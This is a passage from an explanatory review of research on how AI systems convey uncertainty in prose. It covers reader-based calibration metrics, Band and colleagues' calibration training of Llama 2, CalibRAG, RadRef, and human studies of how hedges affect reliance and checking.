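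The usual remedy is coarsening, which means grouping similar texts and treating each group as one signal. The method in *Explanations are a Means to an End* divides the data into two parts, using the first to estimate how often each outcome occurs in each group and the second to check the resulting decisions. It tries different numbers of groups and rejects any grouping whose average payoff is more than 0.01 higher on the first part than on the second. It then keeps the remaining grouping with the highest payoff.

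Coarsening is a form of garbling, so it can discard real information but cannot add any. In the reliance paper, Guo and colleagues therefore treat the coarsened benchmark as a lower bound and the overfitted one as an upper bound. Their main analysis of the LSAT experiment uses the overfitted benchmark, which exaggerates how well anyone could have told good advice from bad and so inflates the discrimination loss. They reached the same conclusions when they repeated the analysis with coarsened texts.

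People who read the original texts may outperform a coarsened benchmark, because they may notice details that the grouping removed. Guo and colleagues recommend giving participants the same coarsened signals. For AI prose, this would mean showing them a summary category instead of the answer, so the study would no longer test the answer itself. Another option, used in the 2025 paper on house prices and deepfakes, is to train a program to predict outcomes from the texts and check it on data not used in training. The ideal agent then acts on the program's probabilities, so the benchmark estimate depends on how accurate and well calibrated the program is.

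How the claims are grouped can strongly affect the result. In the hundred claims, grouping by hedge recovers the full value of the graded text, but grouping by topic would make the text seem worthless if every topic had equal numbers of strong and weak claims. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) warns that there are so many ways to reduce a text to a few categories that a researcher can easily find one that fits the data by chance, and then think of a convincing reason for it. An evaluator can reduce this risk by choosing the categories, such as stated percentages or hedge phrases, before looking at the outcomes.

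## How has reader-based calibration been applied to long AI answers?

Band and colleagues used readers' beliefs to test long answers and to train a model to write better ones. They presented the work at a machine-learning conference in 2024 and used models from 2023, so their figures are weak evidence about current systems. Later researchers have mostly reused parts of the method and changed others.

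### Calibration defined through a reader

A model is linguistically calibrated for a particular reader if the beliefs that reader forms from its texts are calibrated. In the weakest version of the definition, only the reader's top answer matters:

Pr(top answer is right | reader gives it probability β) = β, for every β

This is confidence calibration, applied to a reader instead of a classifier. Stricter versions apply classwise and distribution calibration to the reader in the same way. By Zhao and colleagues' theorem, each protects the same family of decisions as before.

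A 2022 definition of calibration covered only remarks with a single claim, such as "I'm not sure, but my guess is Los Angeles". The new definition gives the same result for such remarks and also works for a page of prose. However, it makes calibration depend on both the model and the reader. If one person takes "likely" to mean a probability of 0.75 and another takes it to mean 0.60, the same model can be calibrated for the first reader but not the second.

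### From a quiz question to a reader's belief

Testing a model this way requires texts, questions about them and known answers. Band and colleagues started with existing quiz questions as stand-ins for the questions people face in real decisions. For example, a language model turned a question about the classic book in which a boy hides in a ship's barrel of apples into an open-ended request, "Write a paragraph about the classic book in which...". The model under test then wrote the paragraph without seeing the original question.

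The reader then gets the original question and the paragraph, lists every answer to the question that the paragraph offers, and gives each answer a probability based on what the paragraph says. Listing the answers is a separate step because the possible answers to an open question include every string of words, and no program can output a probability for each.

In this case the calibrated model wrote that there was a 75% chance the book was *Treasure Island*, 15% *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, 5% *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer* and 5% some other book. A reader who copies these numbers has a top belief of 0.75 in *Treasure Island*, which is the right answer. Reader ECE compares readers' top beliefs with how often their top answers are right, over thousands of questions.

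In most of the tests, the reader was Claude 2, a language model from Anthropic, with one prompt for each step. A Claude model also judged whether the top answer matched the true one, so that "HER2-negative breast cancer" would match a longer name for the same disease. If a paragraph offered no answer, the evaluation counted it as wrong and fully confident.

### Training on the reader's log score

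The calibrated model was Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, trained in two stages. In the first, Llama wrote eight paragraphs for each request, and Claude 2 summarised them in one paragraph, stating each claim with a confidence that reflected how often it appeared. If nearly all the drafts named the same band, the summary named it with near certainty. Llama then learned from 10,000 examples to write such summaries directly.

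The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The reward was the log score of the reader's belief in the true answer *y*:

reward = ln *f*(*x*, *z*)<sub>*y*</sub>

The *Treasure Island* paragraph scores ln 0.75, or −0.29. If the book had been *Tom Sawyer*, the same paragraph would have scored ln 0.05, or −3.0.

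Band and colleagues trained two smaller networks to imitate Claude's two reading steps, because calling Claude for every paragraph would have been too expensive. The second network assigns a probability to one answer at a time, so its probabilities need not add up to 1. A text could therefore score higher by raising the probabilities of several incompatible answers. Scaling up probabilities from a total of 1 to a total of *Z* raises the log score by ln *Z*. To prevent this, they subtracted a penalty of λ|1 − *Z*|. Since ln *Z* is never more than *Z* − 1, the penalty exceeds the increase for any λ above 1. They used 5, so doubling every probability would raise the log score by 0.69, but the penalty would be 5.

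For comparison, they also trained Llama 2 for factuality on the same questions. In this version, the first stage used no confidence statements, and the reward in the second stage depended only on whether the paragraph gave the right answer.

### Accuracy and reader ECE

The table shows how often the top answer was right, followed by the reader ECE. Both figures for the biographies apply to individual claims.

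| Test | Llama 2, trained for factuality | Llama 2, trained for calibration | GPT-4, plain request |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 63.3%, 0.367 | 64.7%, 0.108 | 78.0%, 0.220 |
| Jeopardy (general knowledge) | 64.1%, 0.359 | 65.7%, 0.088 | 77.6%, 0.224 |
| SciQ (school and college science) | 56.1%, 0.439 | 56.9%, 0.213 | 66.2%, 0.338 |
| BioASQ (biomedical research) | 38.0%, 0.620 | 38.9%, 0.342 | 62.1%, 0.379 |
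| Biographies | 39.9%, 0.601 | 46.8%, 0.266 | 71.8%, 0.282 |

All the training questions came from TriviaQA, so the other rows show how well the training carried over to other questions. The calibrated model had a much lower ECE than the factuality-trained one on every test, without being less accurate. Reinforcement learning contributed to both its accuracy and its lower ECE. After the first stage alone, accuracy on TriviaQA was 61.0% and reader ECE was 0.166.

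Calibration got worse as the questions got harder. If all the calibration error was overconfidence, readers gave the top answer an average probability of about 0.73 on BioASQ (0.389 accuracy plus 0.342 calibration error) and about 0.76 on TriviaQA. The model's accuracy was 26 percentage points lower on BioASQ, so its hedging may hardly have changed with the subject.

One of its BioASQ paragraphs was about the enzymes needed for a particular cell signal. It gave a 70% chance to a protein complex that isn't one of these enzymes, 20% to an enzyme called Rheb and 10% to the right answer, the Rag enzymes. The factuality-trained model named something else without hedging.

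GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, was far more accurate than the small calibrated model. Asking it to state its uncertainty as probabilities barely changed its ECE on TriviaQA, from 0.220 to 0.212. Showing it eight examples of summarised drafts lowered its ECE to 0.119, with an accuracy of 80.4%. The small calibrated model matched that ECE, but its readers had the right answer only 65% of the time, so ECE would be little help in choosing which of the two to consult.

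### The study with people

The human study used 1,008 TriviaQA questions, with a paragraph from each of three models:

| Model | Top answer right | Reader ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for factuality | 59.6% | 0.404 |
| Calibrated, first stage only | 57.4% | 0.163 |
| Calibrated, both stages | 60.1% | 0.116 |

The accuracy figures have a margin of error of about three points, so they don't show that any model is more accurate than another. The differences in ECE between the factuality-trained model and the other two are far larger than their margins. The results are close to those with Claude as the reader.

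The people in this study were annotators, however, and their task differed from ordinary reading. For each paragraph, they saw both the question and the true answer. They reported the highest probability that the paragraph supported for any answer, and whether that answer was right. Their instructions were to take the text literally, and included examples with explicit percentages.

Band and colleagues also selected annotators who interpreted text in the expected way. They gave 117 crowdworkers a first test item, which 32 answered as expected, and chose the best 15 after a second test that took about an hour. They later dropped five whose agreement with Claude had fallen sharply. This is a reasonable way to remove careless annotators, but it would also remove careful ones who read hedges differently from Claude.

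The study shows that people can recover the confidence stated in these paragraphs, and that this confidence was much better calibrated than a flat assertion. It doesn't show what someone who came across a paragraph without instructions would believe. Band and colleagues acknowledge that many of the model's confidence statements are percentages, which leave little to interpret.

### Readers without knowledge of their own

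Claude and the annotators were both told to ignore anything they already knew about the answer. This makes sense for evaluating the text, because a reader who knows that the boy in the barrel is Jim Hawkins would get the question right after reading any paragraph, and the result would not be evidence about the model. It also fits the people most at risk, who have only the answer to go on.

But the instruction removes the cases in which text and knowledge interact. Many adults would rule out *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* because it has little to do with ships. If they discard its 15% and keep the other candidates in proportion, their belief in *Treasure Island* rises to 0.75/0.85, or 0.88. Readers can make this adjustment when the text lists candidates with probabilities, but not when it gives only a flat wrong answer. The test can't detect that advantage, or any harm the text does by leading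 a reader to abandon a correct belief.

### Plain text read as certainty

The factuality-trained paragraphs contain no statements of confidence, so the evaluation with Claude gave their top answers a probability of 1. Their ECE therefore equals one minus their accuracy. On TriviaQA, for example, accuracy was 63.3% and ECE was 0.367. The annotators, who had been asked to read literally, treated the plain paragraphs in almost the same way.

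Ordinary readers may well doubt a chatbot's plain assertions. If they believed each one at 0.85, the factuality-trained model's ECE on TriviaQA would be 0.85 − 0.633, or about 0.22. If they believed each one at about 0.74, its ECE would be 0.741 − 0.633, or 0.108, the same as the calibrated model's. Readers this sceptical might also discount the hedged paragraphs, which would change the calibrated model's ECE too. The size of the calibrated text's advantage therefore depends on how people read plain text, which the experiment fixed in advance.

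The comparison also lacks a cheap alternative. Suppose a program added "I am 63% sure of this" to every paragraph by the factuality-trained model, using its average accuracy on TriviaQA, and readers believed it. Their ECE would then be the gap between 0.633 and the accuracy on each test:

| Test | Fixed label of 63% | Calibrated model |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | under 0.01 | 0.108 |
| Jeopardy | 0.01 | 0.088 |
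| SciQ | 0.07 | 0.213 |
| BioASQ | 0.25 | 0.342 |
| Biographies | 0.23 | 0.266 |

The label scores best every time, even though it only hedges uniformly. To check that their model had not learned to do the same, Band and colleagues plotted accuracy against readers' confidence. Confidence varied widely, and accuracy rose with it.

So the calibrated text does have resolution, but the result tables don't show how much. On TriviaQA, the fixed label would have a Brier loss of 0.633 × 0.367 = 0.232 on the top answer. The uncertainty of 0.228 plus the square of the ECE is 0.240, and the calibrated model's loss is at least 0.240 minus its resolution. A resolution a little above 0.008 could therefore be enough to give it a lower loss than the label, and the graded hedges in the hundred claims had a resolution of 0.04. GPT-4's plain assertions, read as certain, would have a loss of 0.220, so the calibrated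 model's loss could be higher or lower than theirs.

### One question and one answer per paragraph

Reader ECE uses only the reader's top answer. As with classifiers, this is enough for people who either give that answer or say "I don't know". When asked what Hiram Percy Maxim invented for guns, the calibrated model gave 50% to the Maxim gun, 25% to the machine gun and 25% to the silencer, which is the right answer. ECE records a wrong answer believed at 0.50, and would record the same thing if the text had given the silencer 1%. The difference would matter to a museum curator deciding whether to look into the silencer, and it changes the log score, which is −1.4 at 25% and −4.6 at 1%.

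The quiz also has only one question per paragraph, and the request for the paragraph is built around the answer to that question. In all eight quiz examples that Band and colleagues print in full, the candidate answers appear in the paragraph's first two sentences, so the quiz mostly tests the paragraph's opening.

Later parts of a long answer may be less well calibrated. Amit and colleagues tracked calibration along long outputs with one right result, such as matrix products. With a common measure of the model's own confidence, expected calibration error (ECE) rose from about 0.2 near the beginning to above 0.5 near the end. One type of correction reversed the pattern, so that error was high at the start and much lower afterwards. The tests used the model's probabilities for individual entries and involved no readers, but the results are a reason to ask readers questions that cover the whole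 text.

The biography test comes closer to doing that. The calibrated model and the others each wrote biographies of 500 people with Wikipedia pages. Claude 2 split the texts into claims, left out the subjective ones, checked the rest against Wikipedia and assigned each a confidence level. For hedges expressed in words, it was given values for ten phrases from a study of human readers, such as 0.15 for "unlikely" and 0.75 for "likely", and it estimated the others itself. According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), language models tend to assign higher probabilities to such phrases than people do, so Claude may have rated some of the hedged claims as more confident than a person would.

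This test checks many more claims, but the reader no longer answers a question that matters to them, so it is closer to grading the wording of each sentence. Every claim counts equally, whether it gives someone's profession or the year of a minor award.

It also rewards vagueness. Band and colleagues were surprised that accuracy rose along with calibration, and attributed this to a larger share of less precise claims, which are easier to get right. For example, "worked in motor racing" is more likely to be right than a list of teams and dates. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) deliberately rewrites uncertain claims as more general ones, and finds a clear trade-off between how factual and how specific an answer is. Part of the rise from 39.9% to 46.8% may come from that trade-off, which would make the answers less useful to readers who needed the details.

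### What the log score rewards

Band and colleagues justify their reward by strict propriety, which means that a forecast's expected score is highest when it matches the true distribution of answers given the question. That distribution may be spread over several outcomes for tomorrow's weather, but if a quiz asks which planet's atmosphere the Galileo probe entered in December 1995, it gives Jupiter a probability of 1. Taken literally, this justification implies that the best possible answer to a quiz question always states the right answer with certainty, so it gives no reason to hedge.

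As with the Brier loss, the reason is that the model has limited information. Suppose it has two candidate answers to each of 100 questions, and the one it favours is right 70 times, but it can't distinguish those 70 questions from the other 30. The average reward is highest, at −0.61, if readers give the favoured answer a probability of 0.70, and falls to −0.93 if they give it 0.95. A model that learned to recognise the 30 exceptions could do better, up to a reward of zero. The log score therefore rewards a model both for having better information and for conveying how reliable its answers are.

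The definition of linguistic calibration does not need such a correction, because it requires only that readers' beliefs match frequencies. Readers can meet that requirement even when the model's knowledge is modest.

A separate difficulty is getting a model to put its own uncertainty into words. *SelfReflect* (2025) compares a model's summary of its possible answers with the answers it actually gives when asked many times. This measures how faithfully the summary describes those answers, which may themselves be wrong. Models from several developers failed to describe the spread of their answers, even when they reasoned first or had special training. They succeeded when the prompt included several of their own sampled answers.

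The first stage of Llama's training used the same kind of sampling. When Claude 2 summarised eight drafts by the original Llama for each test request, readers' accuracy on TriviaQA was 63.7% and their expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.112, about the same as for the fully trained model. On SciQ the summaries did worse than the trained model, with an ECE of 0.295 against 0.213. The trained model is also more practical because it needs to write only one paragraph for each request.

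### Why the evaluation didn't use the training score

Band and colleagues could not judge a model by the log loss it was trained on, because that loss is infinite for a reader who gives the true answer zero probability, and plain text read literally has this effect whenever it is wrong. In training, they treated any probability below 0.0001 as 0.0001, which limits the loss to 9.2. This makes the reward no longer quite proper, because cutting a very small probability to zero does not lower it.

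They also chose the final version of each model by ECE, keeping whichever of the five saved versions with the highest reward had the lowest ECE on separate validation questions. For the factuality-trained model, this rule selects the most accurate version, because that model's ECE is one minus its accuracy. The rule therefore selected the factuality-trained model for accuracy and the calibrated model for calibration, and ECE is also the measure that the results emphasise.

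A Brier score could have served for both training and testing. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trains models with a reward of 1 for a right answer, minus the Brier score of their stated confidence. For a reward of this form, it matters that the Brier score is bounded. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right and the model states *p* as its confidence, the expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², so a likelier answer always has a higher expected reward. With the log loss instead, an answer with an even chance of being right would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, so the model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero, for a reward of 0. The reward for Llama avoids this problem differently, by counting only the reader's belief in the true answer.

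The choice of scoring rule also appears to affect what a model learns. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares five strictly proper rules as rewards for models that predict events. After a limited amount of training, the model rewarded with the log score had the lowest ECE, while the model rewarded with the Brier score was best at ranking events that happened above events that didn't. These forecasts were scored directly, without a reader. If the pattern carries over to long text, evaluating with ECE would favor a log reward, while a Brier reward might produce hedges that better separate true claims from false ones.

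### Confidence outside the prose

The closest successor to this work, *Reliable Decision-Making via Calibration-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024), replaces the hedges with a number. Jang, Cho and colleagues object that the earlier method requires training three language models, relies on an unstable form of reinforcement learning, and doesn't directly apply to systems that look up documents before they answer. When Llama-3.1-8B, a model from 2024, received a retrieved document, its answers became more accurate but also more overconfident.

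Jang and colleagues' system, CalibRAG, retrieves 20 documents for a request. For each document, a trained predictor estimates how likely a user is to answer the underlying question correctly after reading guidance based on that document. The system writes its guidance from the document with the highest estimate and shows the user the guidance and the estimate. The user in these experiments was another copy of Llama. To train the predictor, the researchers had this simulated user answer each question ten times and recorded how often it was right.

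On HotpotQA, a set of trivia questions, the simulated user was right 42.4% of the time, with an ECE of 0.106. With two other ways of ranking the documents, accuracy was 38.5% and 35.0%, and ECE was 0.248 and 0.477, respectively. Their poor calibration isn't surprising, because they produce relevance scores that were not designed as probabilities.

Jang and colleagues also report Brier scores, which allows the comparison with a fixed label that is missing for the earlier work. Someone who always stated the average accuracy of 42.4% would have a Brier loss of 0.424 × 0.576 = 0.244. CalibRAG's loss is 0.206, so its confidence does separate good guidance from bad. The result is less encouraging with the older Llama 2:

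| Question set | Accuracy | ECE | CalibRAG's Brier loss | Loss of a fixed label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (Llama 3.1) | 42.4% | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.244 |
| Natural Questions (Llama 2) | 37.4% | 0.258 | 0.287 | 0.234 |
| WebQA (Llama 2) | 40.5% | 0.217 | 0.262 | 0.241 |

In the last two rows, CalibRAG clearly beat the rival system SelfRAG, whose losses were above 0.50. But a constant prediction at the right level would have beaten both.

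These figures describe the displayed number, not the user's belief, so they equal reader ECE only for a user who adopts the number unchanged. With one number for the whole guidance, the user also can't tell which sentence is doubtful. *LoVeC* addresses this by training a model to add a numerical confidence to each statement as it writes, but it checks those numbers against the facts without asking any readers.

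### Several readers and a comparison without text

*AlphaBet* (2026) evaluates an AI agent that searches for evidence about future events and then states probabilities. To tell whether an improvement comes from better evidence or better use of it, the experiment gives the same collections of evidence to four AI readers, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It then measures how much the Brier loss falls when only the evidence changes and when only the reader changes. Each combination of reader and evidence source produces 12,752 forecasts on 797 tasks.

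The readers also forecast the events from the question alone, which measures what each reader would have believed without the text. The instruction to ignore one's own knowledge did not provide this measure. The difference between a reader's two forecasts is what the text contributed for that reader. The texts here were search results, but the design could also be used on written answers. When a text lowers the loss of four different readers, the improvement is also less likely to result from one reader's habits.

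### Scoring what a report leaves out

Reader ECE has no way to score a question the text never touches, other than by a convention such as counting it as a confident error. *RadRef* (2026) handles omissions explicitly, in radiology reports. A language model goes through a list of possible findings and marks each as asserted, denied or unmentioned in the report. These become forecasts of 1, 0 and ½. The metric compares them with *I*, a probability of the finding estimated from the image, and measures how much better the report's Brier score is than that of saying nothing:

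- asserted: *I* − ¾
- denied: ¼ − *I*
- unmentioned: 0

A report therefore scores best if it asserts findings with a probability above 0.75, denies those with a probability below 0.25, and leaves out the rest.

Omitting a finding scores better even than hedging it honestly, because the metric treats hedged assertions as plain ones. Suppose the image supports pneumonia at 0.70 and the report calls it "probable". If the metric treated "probable" as 0.70, the report would score 0.04 better than if it had omitted pneumonia. Because the metric treats it as 1, the report scores 0.05 worse. A system trained on this metric would learn to leave out uncertain findings that a doctor might want to check.

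The value of ½ for silence is also a fixed convention. A doctor who reads a chest X-ray report that doesn't mention a broken rib will probably conclude there isn't one, rather than put the chance at 50%. The reader's belief after an omission depends on how common the finding is and on what such reports usually mention, and one could measure it by asking readers.

### Work that grades the claims instead

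Much of the newer research on long answers still aims for models to state their confidence but doesn't test how this affects readers. *UNCLE* (2025) tests whether models writing long answers mark as doubtful the facts they don't know and no others. *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (2026) attaches confidence to the claims in AI-written research reports, but its main comparison with other systems grades the quality of the reports against reference reports. Those grades don't establish that the stated confidence would help anyone make a decision.

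*Think Through Uncertainty* trains calibration separately from factuality because training them together made them interfere with each other. However, the single log reward for Llama improved both at once. The two results don't directly conflict, since they come from different models and measures, but they leave it unclear whether one reader-based reward is enough for a stronger model.

The original method also requires access to a model's parameters, which the developers of most leading systems don't provide. Yeh and colleagues instead rewrite a finished answer so that its hedges match a corrected confidence. Across five model families, this improved calibration by up to 58% on the kinds of question used to set it up. However, the answers were single sentences, and a rewriter for long text would also have to decide which claims to hedge. The calibrated Llama hedges nearly every sentence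 in its paragraphs, which leaves that choice to the reader.

None of these later papers repeats the full test on a recent model, in which people read its long answers and report what they believe. Tao and colleagues still provide the closest figures for newer models, but they tested only short answers and estimated readers' beliefs from the wording.

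## What do experiments with human readers show?

The most detailed measurements of what people believe after reading AI text come from research on short answers. Steyvers and colleagues showed 301 people in the United States an AI's answers to questions, usually with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Unlike the annotators in Band and colleagues' human evaluation, these readers did not have the correct answers. The study appeared as a preprint in 2024, and UC Irvine (2025) announced its publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025.

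### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which range from high-school to professional level. The small version of GPT-4o gave short answers to trivia questions. Steyvers and colleagues chose 350 multiple-choice questions per model and 336 trivia questions so that each model's internal confidence ranged from low to high. Each participant judged 40 answers for a fixed payment of $8 or $5, about $12 an hour.

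The calibration gap is the difference between the reader ECE and the ECE of the model's internal confidence in the same answers. The discrimination gap is the corresponding difference in how well readers and the model separate right answers from wrong ones. Its measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For the 122 participants who read the models' ordinary explanations, the results were:

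| Model | ECE of model, readers | Calibration gap | AUC of model, readers | Discrimination gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104, 0.264 | 0.160 | 0.751, 0.589 | 0.162 |
| PaLM2 | 0.154, 0.291 | 0.137 | 0.746, 0.602 | 0.144 |
| GPT-4o | 0.141, 0.165 | 0.024 | 0.781, 0.593 | 0.188 |

On the multiple-choice questions, readers mostly erred by trusting the answers too much. The calibration gap for GPT-4o was small even though its readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The model's own confidence in its trivia answers was somewhat too low, which raised its ECE.

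Knowing the subject did not seem to help. Among readers of GPT-3.5's answers, those who expected to get more than half the questions on a topic right had an AUC of 0.600, compared with 0.579 for the others. The two groups had almost the same ECE.

### Wording, length and matched confidence

Another 179 participants read answers in which the model wrote that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". Readers' confidence rose with each step, for all three models. Length also raised confidence, which was highest after long explanations and lowest after bare statements such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while a bare statement had about nine. But the long explanations did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements. An AI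 that writes more can therefore make readers confident enough to act without giving them any better reason to do so.

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. Different participants had seen the same question with different wordings, so the researchers could keep only the ratings where wording and confidence agreed. For GPT-3.5, they kept ratings of the "not sure" wording when the model's confidence was at most 0.65 and of the "sure" wording when it was above 0.75.

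| Model | Reader ECE, ordinary to matched | Calibration gap closed | Reader AUC, ordinary to matched | Discrimination gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.264 to 0.150 | 71% | 0.589 to 0.694 | 65% |
| PaLM2 | 0.291 to 0.225 | 48% | 0.602 to 0.652 | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 0.165 to 0.111 | all of it | 0.593 to 0.689 | 51% |

These figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same ratings. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, reader ECE was 0.203 and AUC was 0.649, a little over half the improvement from the best cut-offs. That average includes poor cut-offs, so sensible ones chosen in advance would probably do better. No participant read a series of answers that all had matched wording.

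The prompts also changed more than the hedge. The researchers got "not sure" answers by asking the model to explain why it was unsure, and one such explanation named a different option as correct. They therefore ran another experiment with 81 participants, where the models rewrote their ordinary explanations to sound more or less sure. Matched wording again improved both measures, with an AUC of 0.678 for GPT-3.5 and 0.689 for PaLM2.

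### Better beliefs without better answers

The participants with multiple-choice questions also picked an answer themselves after seeing the AI's. With GPT-3.5, they were right 51% of the time and the model was right 52% of the time. With PaLM2, they were right 45% of the time and the model 47%. They chose the AI's answer in 82% of cases. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions. Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved their beliefs but not their choices.

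The value of information explains why. Suppose a hedge correctly tells a reader that option C has a 40% chance of being right. A reader who knows nothing about the subject can only give the other three options a 20% chance each, so C is still the best choice. The hedge could change the choice of a reader who knows something about the subject, or help any reader decide whether to look up the answer. But these participants knew little about the subjects, and their task did not include deciding whether to look anything up.

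### Hedges that lead people to check

Even small differences in wording can affect whether people rely on an answer. In a simulated trivia task, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that 4% of people relied on an answer introduced with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 84% with "I'm pretty confident it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's".

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedges by asking 404 crowdworkers eight yes-or-no medical questions. All participants could search the internet to check answers, and each received $5 regardless of how many they got right. One group worked without AI. The others saw answers based on real responses from Microsoft's Copilot, which were right on four of the eight questions. In one of these groups, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". In another,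 half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

First-person hedges reduced agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised the accuracy of people's final answers from 63.9% to 72.8%. With impersonal hedges, agreement was 77.6% and accuracy was 67.9%, but neither change was statistically significant. People without AI answered 74.2% of the questions correctly. On the questions the AI got wrong, people without AI were right 64.7% of the time, compared with 33.0% for people who saw its unhedged answers.

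The gain from first-person hedges is surprising because Kim and colleagues assigned the hedges at random. Hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than unhedged ones, so an ideal agent would have gained nothing from the hedges. They seem to have worked by prompting people to consult other sources. People in the first-person group reported searching the internet themselves for 34.1% of the hedged answers and 23.0% of the unhedged ones.

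Whether random hedges help should therefore depend on how accurate the AI is. In the first-person group, a hedge lowered people's accuracy by 3.0 percentage points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong. If these effects stayed the same for other systems, the gains and losses would balance at an AI accuracy of about 74%, since 0.74 × 3.0 is roughly 0.26 × 8.4. Impersonal hedges lowered people's accuracy by 11.7 points when the AI was right and raised it by 15.2 points when it was wrong, so the gains and losses would balance at about 57%. These are rough figures from an exploratory analysis, and people might treat a more accurate system differently. But they suggest that random hedging could help users of an inaccurate system and harm users of an accurate one.

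### Well-placed and misplaced hedges

Hedges should help more when they appear on wrong answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested this in a joint task where people could accept or reject each turn. When the researchers used the known answers to hedge only the wrong turns, acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct turns hardly changed.

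A real system can only estimate where its errors are. In another condition, 69% of the hedged turns were wrong and 31% were right. The hedges reduced acceptance of the wrong turns from 57% to 41%, which was not statistically significant, and acceptance of the right ones from 87% to 49%. Out of 100 hedged turns, people would accept about 11 fewer wrong turns (69 × 0.158) and about 11 fewer right ones (31 × 0.37). These hedges are worthwhile only if accepting a wrong turn does more harm than rejecting a right one.

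A system can also show its uncertainty separately for different parts of an answer. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with AI answers, half of them right, and paid $12 an hour. Participants saw one of four versions:

- no information about uncertainty
- one score for the whole answer
- a diagram with a score for each reasoning step
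- shading on the words the model was less sure of

Accuracy was 65.7% without scores and between 61.7% and 64.8% with them, but the differences were not significant. Shading individual words increased how often people agreed with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. The diagram made people check less. They clicked on a source for 31.8% of the questions, compared with 55.7% for people who saw no scores, and ran fewer web searches. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people felt able to judge the answer from the diagram, but they were no more accurate than people who saw no scores.

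The scores came from the model, and more accurate ones might have helped. The researchers also planned the sample size to detect a doubling of the odds, so they could have missed a small improvement. Still, the results differ from those of Kim and colleagues, who found that a brief hedge led to more checking. Readers can apparently use detailed information about uncertainty as a substitute for searching.

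### How people check long answers

Mei and colleagues had 12 people think aloud as they read long answers from AI models. The readers were often suspicious of exact dates, numbers and names, partly because they expected AI models to invent such details. They usually wanted to look these up on the web, which they considered quick. For vague statements or unfamiliar terms, they preferred to ask the model to explain. If a whole passage seemed doubtful, they rarely checked it claim by claim. Instead, they considered asking for a new version, comparing the passage with another model's answer, or ignoring it. They did not pursue some doubts because the point was minor or hard to check.

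Mei and colleagues then built U-Lens, a program that marks doubtful parts of an answer, ranks them, explains each doubt and suggests how to check it. They compared it with a simpler display that labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support. Eighteen regular chatbot users, aged 18 to 26, each received $20 and reviewed one text with each tool, as if preparing it for a teammate. They had to make exactly five checks on each text.

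Participants used an average of 1.75 of their five checks on correct statements with the labels, but only 0.13 with U-Lens. They also finished faster with U-Lens, in 22.3 minutes instead of 28.8. Their judgments about the statements they checked were right 72.5% of the time with U-Lens and 62.5% with the labels, but this difference was not significant with so few participants. Much of U-Lens's marking used the same statistical estimates as the sentence labels, so the improvement probably came in large part from how U-Lens ranked and explained the doubts.

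People can make few wasted checks and still miss errors elsewhere. Six participants worried that following the marked passages gave them a fragmented or incomplete view of the text, and one said there was no way they would check a sentence that U-Lens had left unmarked. Such a tool directs readers to likely errors but may also make them less careful with the rest of the text.

### What makes a decision good or bad

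Researchers often say that people in such experiments rely on AI too much. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that an experiment can support this kind of criticism only if it gave participants enough information to work out the best decision.

Participants first need to know the payoffs. In one of the paper's examples, people decide whether to book a flight that may be delayed:

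| | On time | Delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Book | 0.5 | −1 |
| Don't book | −0.5 | 0.8 |

With these payoffs, booking is the better choice if the chance of a delay is below 36%. Someone who books at 30% has decided well, even if the flight is late. But a participant who doesn't know the payoffs might treat both mistakes as equally bad and book at 40%. The researchers would count that as an error, although it is the best response to the payoffs the participant had in mind.

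Participants also need a prior, meaning the probability of each outcome before they see the AI's advice, unless the advice includes the final probability. Suppose an AI correctly classifies 80% of delayed flights and 80% of on-time ones, and it predicts a delay. If 10% of flights are late, the chance of a delay is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or 31%, and booking is the right choice. If half of flights are late, the chance is 80%, and booking is the wrong choice. Someone who knows only that the AI is 80% accurate cannot tell whether to book.

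Participants should be paid by the same rule that is used to analyze their answers. If they earn the same whatever they answer, they have no financial reason to spend time on a hard question. When researchers ask for beliefs, they can pay by a proper scoring rule and later evaluate the same answers under other payoffs. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) paid its 588 participants $2 plus a bonus of up to $3. The bonus depended on the confidence they reported, and reporting it truthfully was their best strategy.

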